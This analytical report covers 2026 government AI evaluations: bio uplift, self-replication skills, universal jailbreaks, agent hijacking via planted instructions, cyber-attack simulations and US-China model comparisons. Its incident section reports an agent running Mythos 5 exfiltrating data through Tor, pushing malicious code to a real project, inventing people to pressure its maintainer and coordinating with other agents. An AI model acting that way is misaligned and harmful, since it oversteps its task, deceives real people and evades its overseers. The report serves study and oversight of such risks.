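In biology and chemistry, AISI used two private sets of more than 280 questions each. The experts, most of whom had doctorates, averaged 38% on the biology set, so a model that scored 60% higher in relative terms got about 61%. Models were much better than experts at troubleshooting experiments but struggled to design plasmids (circular pieces of DNA) from start to finish.

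AISI also tested whether models help people without scientific training. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Hong and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their laboratory trial, where AI did not make novices significantly more likely to complete the core tasks. The two results are compatible, because a beginner can have a sound protocol and still fail to carry it out. AISI says novices in its own studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more did better, though this may be because more diligent participants used it more.

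The self-replication tasks test skills that a model would need in order to copy itself onto other computers, such as passing an identity check or buying computing power. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on other computers and staying there. AISI tested these skills separately and in simplified form, so a 60% score doesn't mean a 60% chance of escape. For example, a model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

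For every system it tested, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many kinds of harmful request. Jailbreaking one system on biological requests took an expert 10 minutes, while jailbreaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public contest, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

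### What readers lose without names

The comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours is hard to interpret because AISI does not name the two systems. The gap could mean that one company greatly improved its safeguards in six months, or it could be a difference between two companies that might have existed all along. The second explanation is quite possible, since AISI reports that some very recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks while others took specialists many hours. Without the names, customers also can't tell which products to avoid.

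Because AISI plots only the best score so far, the line can't fall, and it would look the same whether one company set every record or five companies took turns. Readers can't compare a result with the developer's system card, repeat the test on the same model, or check the dates. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later checkpoint but plotted it at the original release date, which may make progress look slower than it was.

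AISI says it left out names because the report is meant to show broad trends, not to rank companies. Publishing names could also have misled readers about the public products, because some of the versions tested had different safeguards. It could also have helped attackers choose the most weakly protected systems.

AISI also depends on the companies' goodwill, because their agreements with it are voluntary. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before that model's release on 1 September 2026. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI had begun naming models by then, but the reports cite American policy as the reason, not anything AISI published. In October a minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's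 Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Agreeing to keep models anonymous in return for early access is reasonable if the main aim is to warn the government and help companies fix faults, but it serves readers poorly if they want to compare rivals. AISI promised regular editions of the report but had listed no second one by 25 November 2026. It published more results about named models instead.

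### The cyber horizon

AISI also uses METR's method to measure hacking ability by the length of task a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, focuses on the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

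In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow to about 2.8 times its length in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. The second estimate uses only models released since late 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason before they answer. The Trends Report's chart goes back to early 2023, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of starting date. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

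Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt, and the sixth as consistently once AISI lifted the token limit.

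AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. It keeps the limit low and uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed limit holds them back more than it does older models. The horizon is fair in that every model gets the same budget, but it probably understates how much more dangerous the newest models are when an attacker is willing to let them run longer.

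### "The Last Ones"

Models have more room to improve on AISI's simulated networks than on its shorter tasks. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on the shorter tasks.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A reader who knew only the name "Mythos Preview" could easily have attributed the older result to the newer, stronger checkpoint.

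Ten attempts are too few to rank Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally likely to finish, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 more than a third of the time. The results are much better evidence that both models can complete such an attack without human help.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI used the same simulation in their joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards disabled.

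| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed it | 1 of 10 | – |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

Kimi K3's average of 17 steps includes its one complete run, and its other nine attempts averaged only about 15. It never gained full control on ExploitBench, so its score of 32% came entirely from credit for earlier stages of an attack. The averages show a clear gap between the American models and Kimi K3, but they aren't enough to tell which American company was ahead. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulation, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

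Kimi K3's single completion would still meet the common threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, putting the model in the same class as much more reliable attackers. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot planned to release its weights within days of the assessment.

The simulation is also easier than a real attack. Nobody defends the network, it has no defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. The designers deliberately included a route to the target. The two institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

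### Agents on the live internet

Making tests more realistic can also make them more dangerous, as AISI learned during a hacking exercise in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It had also invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

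AISI eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of real harm. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind. This means the runs were not fully independent, and the difference between the two models' rates of misbehaviour is less certain than the number of runs suggests.

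AISI had given the agents internet access to let them download tools, as a real attacker would, so they had not broken out of their test environment. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going outside the task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of internet access when models were weaker and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved.

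*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. Anthropic did its own analysis, according to AISI (2026), and AISI planned an independent review by METR.

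AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. Realistic testing had therefore set back AISI's most sensitive work by about two months, while companies were releasing new models every few weeks. The new controls may also make some tests less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet freely.

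### A harder network

AISI ran its next major hacking test with internet access turned off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no planted attack route. The agent started without a login and had to take control of the Windows systems in a fictional company's research department.

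| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs. Success rates clearly distinguish Sol from the two Astra models, but not the Astra models from each other. The Astra models do differ in time and cost, with the newer version needing well under half as much of each.

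A mistake in the network's setup made the task easier than AISI had intended, because the agents could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The network had automatic protection software but no security staff to respond to an attack, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. The next version will test agents from starting points both outside and inside the network.

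Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reports that the centre thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. This is plausible because the centre often sees weaker security practices in real companies.

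All three models in the test came from OpenAI, so the results can't show whether Anthropic or Google had an equally capable model. AISI expects to test other developers' models on the network later.

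## The US government's comparisons of American and Chinese models

Unlike the British Trends Report, most of CAISI's public assessments name every model they cover, and they use the same tests for models from rival companies. The models being assessed are Chinese because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate China's leading models and publish the results. American models are included only for comparison.

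### The first two reports

The series began on 30 September 2025 with DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. As in its later assessments, CAISI ran the model weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

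The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads to get the agent to follow them instead of its user's. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents running on the leading American models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

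In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Its main addition was a censorship test in four languages, which measures how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model's answers agree with. Kimi agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI had enlarged the question set since September and warned against comparing the new scores with the old ones, but it also ran the new test on R1 and R1-0528, which allowed a fair comparison with Kimi.

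Kimi slightly outscored GPT-5 on SMT 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 93% against 92%, and nearly matched it on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro. But on the hacking benchmark Cybench, Kimi solved 40% of the tasks, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, allows the clearest comparison between a developer's results and an independent tester's. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, then about eight months old, on CAISI's own test suite.

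For this report, CAISI added an overall ability scale that uses item response theory to combine results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI estimates a model's lag by comparing its release date with that of the American model with a similar score. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on the nine main benchmarks. The last column compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, one of the two models it had matched in DeepSeek's results.

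| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | V4 Pro minus Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking, agent) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimate) | −14 |
| PortBench (software, agent, held-out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | −16 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, agent) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | −5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (puzzles, held-out) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 | −17 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | +2 |
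| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | −1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | +5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | +1 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | +2 |

V4 Pro scored about 2 points higher than Opus 4.6 on average across the five science and mathematics tests, but 13 points lower across the other four. The choice of benchmark also mattered within software, where V4 Pro trailed by 5 points on the public test and 16 on PortBench. DeepSeek's figures could still be correct despite the disagreement with CAISI. CAISI reproduced the company's own score on GPQA Diamond, so they disagree at least partly about which tests to run.

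The science and mathematics results are also weak evidence of which model is stronger, because most scores are above 90% and leave little room for a gap. A developer that reported mainly such tests could truthfully claim to have caught up.

A dated public list would have let readers verify that CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance. One CAISI chart places the benchmarks DeepSeek chose next to only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags. The chart shows the disagreement clearly but exaggerates the overall gap, so the full table is a better guide to its size.

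### How firm the eight months are

Chance variation in the test results adds little uncertainty to the estimated lag. If V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, the American frontier rose about 460 points on CAISI's scale in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or a little under 60 points a month. V4 Pro's margin of error, 28 points either way, therefore corresponds to about two weeks of progress.

The choice of tests matters much more. The December report on Kimi includes GPT-5's scores on four benchmarks that CAISI also ran on V4 Pro, and V4 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on all four.

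| Benchmark | GPT-5, December 2025 report | V4 Pro, May 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA | 87% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92% | 97% |

CAISI may have changed its setup between the reports, which could account for some of the difference, especially on SWE-bench Verified. Even so, the finding that the two models are equally capable seems to depend on other tests, and the reports don't give both models' scores on any of them. The eight-month figure would have been much easier to check if CAISI had published GPT-5's results on the whole suite.

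### GLM-5.2 and the tests Z.ai didn't report

CAISI finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026 and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). This report compares CAISI's findings with Z.ai's claims in four areas.

| Area | Z.ai's own results | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability | Strongest open model on standard coding tests, roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |
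| Hacking | None | Similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 |
| Agent hijacking | None | More resistant than other open-weight models tested, less than closed American ones |
| Safeguards | None | Refused most openly malicious hacking questions but helped with building exploits |

CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it came out, but did not find it close to Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified and 42% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 87% and 61%. Z.ai had qualified its claim with the words "under similar token consumption". CAISI gave both models the same token budgets, so the comparison is a reasonable test of that claim.

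For the hijacking test, CAISI had each model work in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar events and documests. It planted malicious instructions in them, using 31 publicly available attacks. As a real attacker might, it picked the best attack for each model on a separate set of scenarios, then measured how often that attack worked. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that kept devising new attacks tailored to each model. Hijacking GLM-5.2 took more attempts than hijacking other open-weight models, but fewer than hijacking the closed American ones. This part of the test is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the instructions.

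The safeguards test began with 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks was applied, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. Its willingness to write browser exploits suggests that its refusals depend more on openly malicious wording than on how dangerous the work is. In biology, it answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether those answers complied and how detailed they were, not whether they were correct.

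Z.ai could not have produced the same comparison in a system card because it had no access to PortBench's hidden tasks and presumably couldn't get GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 with the filters off. Readers of its coding results would also have had little reason to notice that hijacking results were missing. CAISI's report states "The developer did not self-report results" in three of the four areas, which shows buyers what to ask Z.ai about, but not whether Z.ai ran such tests and kept the results private or never ran them. CAISI also doesn't list the tests that American developers left out of their own reports, so readers can't tell whether Z.ai disclosed unusually little.

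GLM-5.2's placing is another reason to treat the lags as approximate. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on eight of the same main tests, and their scores were within about 2 points of each other on seven. GLM-5.2 led clearly only in hacking, by 39% to an estimated 32%. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December. The mix of tests may explain much of this difference, because the benchmarks behind the July scale apparently did not include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed badly. The fall in the lag from about eight months to about six is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers were catching up.

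### Objections to the method

Outsiders can't check two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro fell furthest behind Opus 4.6. PortBench is private, though CAISI promised in May to publish a detailed description. ARC Prize controls the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and publishes its own scores, but CAISI averages results differently, so the scores may not match. The third benchmark, CTF-Archive, is public, so other testers can repeat it. V4 Pro trailed by 14 points there, which suggests that secret tests don't fully explain the lag.

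In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026 it compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding those that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

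Both filters are open to question. A model with a higher price per token may still cost less per task if it writes less. V4 Pro did relatively well on public benchmarks, so filtering on them may have removed cheap American models that would have matched it on the private ones. CAISI also compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money a user spends on failed attempts. It excluded PortBench because its cost method couldn't handle the benchmark's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2 because of a technical fault in the GPT-5.4 mini run. The result is useful for choosing between these two models, but it can't support a general claim about American and Chinese prices.

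Another objection is that the GLM-5.2 assessment ran the American models without filters in the ability tests and with filters in the safeguard tests, which shows them at their best in both. Ordinary customers can't use a version of GPT-5.5 that has both the hacking score and the safeguard score in the report. Both of GLM-5.2's results came from the same weights with no added filters. The comparison is therefore more useful to a government asking which country's developers have the strongest technology than to a company choosing a product.

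### A tester with political masters

NIST's announcement of the first report quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI has a conflict of interest when it ranks American companies against Chinese ones, because the secretary in charge of it wants the American ones to win. The choice of what to test also favours American companies. For instance, a censorship test that covers only Chinese government narratives can't detect bias towards any other government.

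The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. According to the article, CAISI's May chart shows a widening gap between the two countries, whereas an index from Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. CAISI's text describes a US lead of roughly eight months but doesn't say that the lead is growing. Both descriptions can be right, because the gap in ability can widen while the lag in months stays the same if progress speeds up in both countries.

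Several findings also favoured Chinese companies or were inconvenient for American ones. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American match, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. CAISI would have had little reason to publish either finding if it wanted only to embarrass Chinese developers.

Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute give CAISI's hacking estimate some outside support. The institute ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its own hacking tasks and simulated networks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. CAISI's placement of GLM-5.2 implies a lag of about four months. The two bodies cooperate, so they aren't wholly independent, but they answer to different governments.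 Their agreement doesn't extend to the eight-month estimate for overall ability.

### The halt in publication

During 2026 the White House took more control over CAISI. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

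In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued to test models internally. Two assessments of Chinese models, the GLM-5.2 report and the joint UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3, still came out in July, so the instruction either had exceptions or was not followed at first.

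The Kimi K3 assessment appears to be the last that CAISI published before 8 November, when the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI had its new name but still no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its research. Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

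Critics fear that this arrangement could lead the government to alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI result. The government can also influence what the public learns by choosing which results to release. Releasing only the reports in which Chinese models did badly would mislead the public, even if each report were accurate.

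Because of the halt, CAISI's published lag estimates predate GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, so they don't show how far apart the two countries' models were at the end of 2026. CAISI's work on American models is even less visible. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none by CAISI.

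The rules for government testing also remain largely private. In September the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records about the government's voluntary testing framework. The White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

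The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee worked on in late June, would make CAISI harder to sideline by writing its duties into law. The bill would also authorise up to $20 million for CAISI and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A legal duty to publish results on a fixed schedule would probably help readers compare American and Chinese models more than moving CAISI would, because officials would have less freedom to choose which comparisons the public sees.

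## Checking whether the scales agree

If two testers use different tasks, agents and budgets but rank the same models in the same order, the ranking probably doesn't depend on either tester's choices. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rank models in much the same order. But newer models are better at almost everything, so two scales can agree overall simply because both place new models above old ones, even if they rank models of the same age differently. Agreement about models of roughly the same age is much stronger evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the tester.

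### Models released years or months apart

The table ranks nine models that have scores on both scales, with 1 as the strongest. The horizons come from METR's revised set of tasks, and most are the values from before METR's March 2026 correction. The three highest horizons are from akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*, and the one for o1 is from Lee. The index scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

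| Model | Release | 50% horizon, minutes | ECI | METR rank | ECI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 126.2 | 9 | 9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 | 142.7 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 141.8 | 7 | 8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 147.1 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 150.00 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 149.97 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 395 | 153.3 | 2 | 3 |
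| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 390 | 156.2 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 870 | 155.0 | 1 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orders match. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ is 1 − 60/720, or 0.92, which is a high correlation. But release date alone predicts METR's ranking of the nine models slightly better than Epoch's index does, with a correlation of 0.97.

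For the last five models, which came out within six months of one another, the correlation falls to 0.6. Two random rankings of five models would agree at least that well about one time in six. METR's estimates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex differ by only about 1%, yet swapping their ranks would raise the correlation to 0.8.

The two scales agree more often about models released further apart. The nine models form 36 pairs, and the scales agree on the order of all 21 pairs released more than six months apart but disagree on 4 of the 15 closer pairs. None of the four is a firm contradiction, because the difference between the two models is well within the margin of error on at least one scale. METR has measured more models than these nine, and including them could change the figures somewhat.

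Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clearer case of disagreement. The forum commenter tdko noted that METR gave its June 2025 version a horizon of 39 minutes on the original tasks and gave Claude Opus 4, released two weeks earlier, 80 minutes. On Epoch's index, Gemini scores almost three points higher than Opus 4, and the two models' intervals barely overlap. tdko pointed out that Gemini had never done especially well on SWE-bench. Both scales may therefore be right, since METR's tasks are mostly software work and Epoch's index covers much more.

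CAISI's scale allows another comparison over a short period. It scored four models released between February and April 2026.

| Model | CAISI scale | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 158.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 155.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 149.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 149.3 |

The models are in the same order on CAISI's and Epoch's scales, except for the bottom two, which are 0.1 points apart on Epoch's. This is fairly good evidence that the order isn't just a result of either method. The gaps between models match less closely. Opus 4.6 is 43% of the way from V4 Pro to GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale but 61% of the way on Epoch's.

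Individual benchmarks agree less closely than these combined scales. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks that shared at least five models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks on the same kind of skill, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks on different kinds. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations, as in METR's series, which runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025. Correlations can be lower for Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024.

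### Predicting horizons from other tests

Another way to compare two scales is to predict one from the other. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons, using about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. The scores explained 85% of the variation in horizons. Single benchmarks explained less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. Surprisingly for a software test, SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less well than guessing the average. These figures are imprecise because the two scales have so few models in common.

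The fitted line gives a horizon in minutes:

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

C is the model's capability on the paper's scale. The table compares the formula with METR's measurements on its original tasks.

| Model | Capability | Predicted horizon, minutes | METR's measurement, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 80 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 |
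| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 |

Both Anthropic models did better than predicted and both OpenAI models did worse. In February 2026, a forecaster added newer tests to Epoch's index, fitted it to the eight models METR had measured since o3, and found the opposite pattern, with Anthropic's models slightly below the prediction and several of OpenAI's above it. The forecaster guessed that METR would give GPT-5.3-Codex about 8.25 hours and Opus 4.6 about 8.7. METR's first estimates were lower for Codex, at 6.5 hours, and higher for Opus, at 14.5.

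The pattern keeps reversing, so it is poor evidence that either scale consistently favours one company. The pattern may depend on which tests go into the prediction. An index with many agent tests already reflects Claude models' strength in that area, so it predicts longer horizons for them.

When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. That rule doesn't work well for individual models. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the index rose by five points and the horizon doubled twice. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex, the index rose by more than six points but the horizon less than doubled. A forecast based on the rule could therefore be too low for one model and too high for another released on the same day, as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were.

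The same question came up in May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of at least 16 hours caused alarm online. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that Mythos was close to the existing trend on Epoch's broader index. Both results could be correct if Mythos had improved more at software than at other things. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the size of the jump on its chart is too uncertain to show that the two measures disagree.

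### One ability or several

We would expect the scales to agree if a single ability determined most test results. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this with principal-component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The method then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

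The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. Epoch also ran the analysis on random data of the same shape to see how large a component chance could produce. The first component was clearly larger than that, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

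The second component is high for models that are good at agent tasks, such as using a computer, and bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch calls this component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding agents.

Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores with those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are. The large first component has two possible explanations. In what Epoch calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Scores would rise together in both worlds, just as two unrelated scales can correlate over time.

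The existence of Claudiness slightly favours the contingent explanation, as does the money that developers spend on specialised training data. Another hint is that the models Kinniment and colleagues tested were improving rapidly at coding but designed no evaluation that METR's staff found useful. A new, unusual test that no developer had trained for would provide better evidence. If the general factor still predicted models' scores on it, that would support the deep explanation. However, outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual.

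Other studies disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two from 2023, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one by Ilic that found only one. It suggests that such conflicts arise partly because the sets of tests cover too few kinds of ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that in psychology, "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A developer could therefore build a model with many skills without any general factor connecting them.

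For readers interested in dangerous abilities, the explanation matters more than the number of factors. If the deep explanation is right, a model's place on a general index would be a good guide to its skill at hacking or virology. If the contingent explanation is right, the index could become a poor guide as soon as a developer trained heavily for one of those subjects or deliberately avoided it.

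### How far Chinese models lag

Published estimates of how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the best closed ones seem to conflict. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking. Epoch's index implies a gap of about four months for Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model in its September data.

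For four Chinese models in Epoch AI's data, the table gives the time since any company first released a model with at least the same score. The last column instead counts from the date when Epoch's trend line for record-setting models reached that score.

| Model | ECI | First model to score as high | Lag behind that model | Lag behind trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 8.5 months | 9.3 months |
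| GLM-5.2 (June) | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months | 8.7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months | 5.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, new version (August) | 155.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 6.3 months | 7.9 months |

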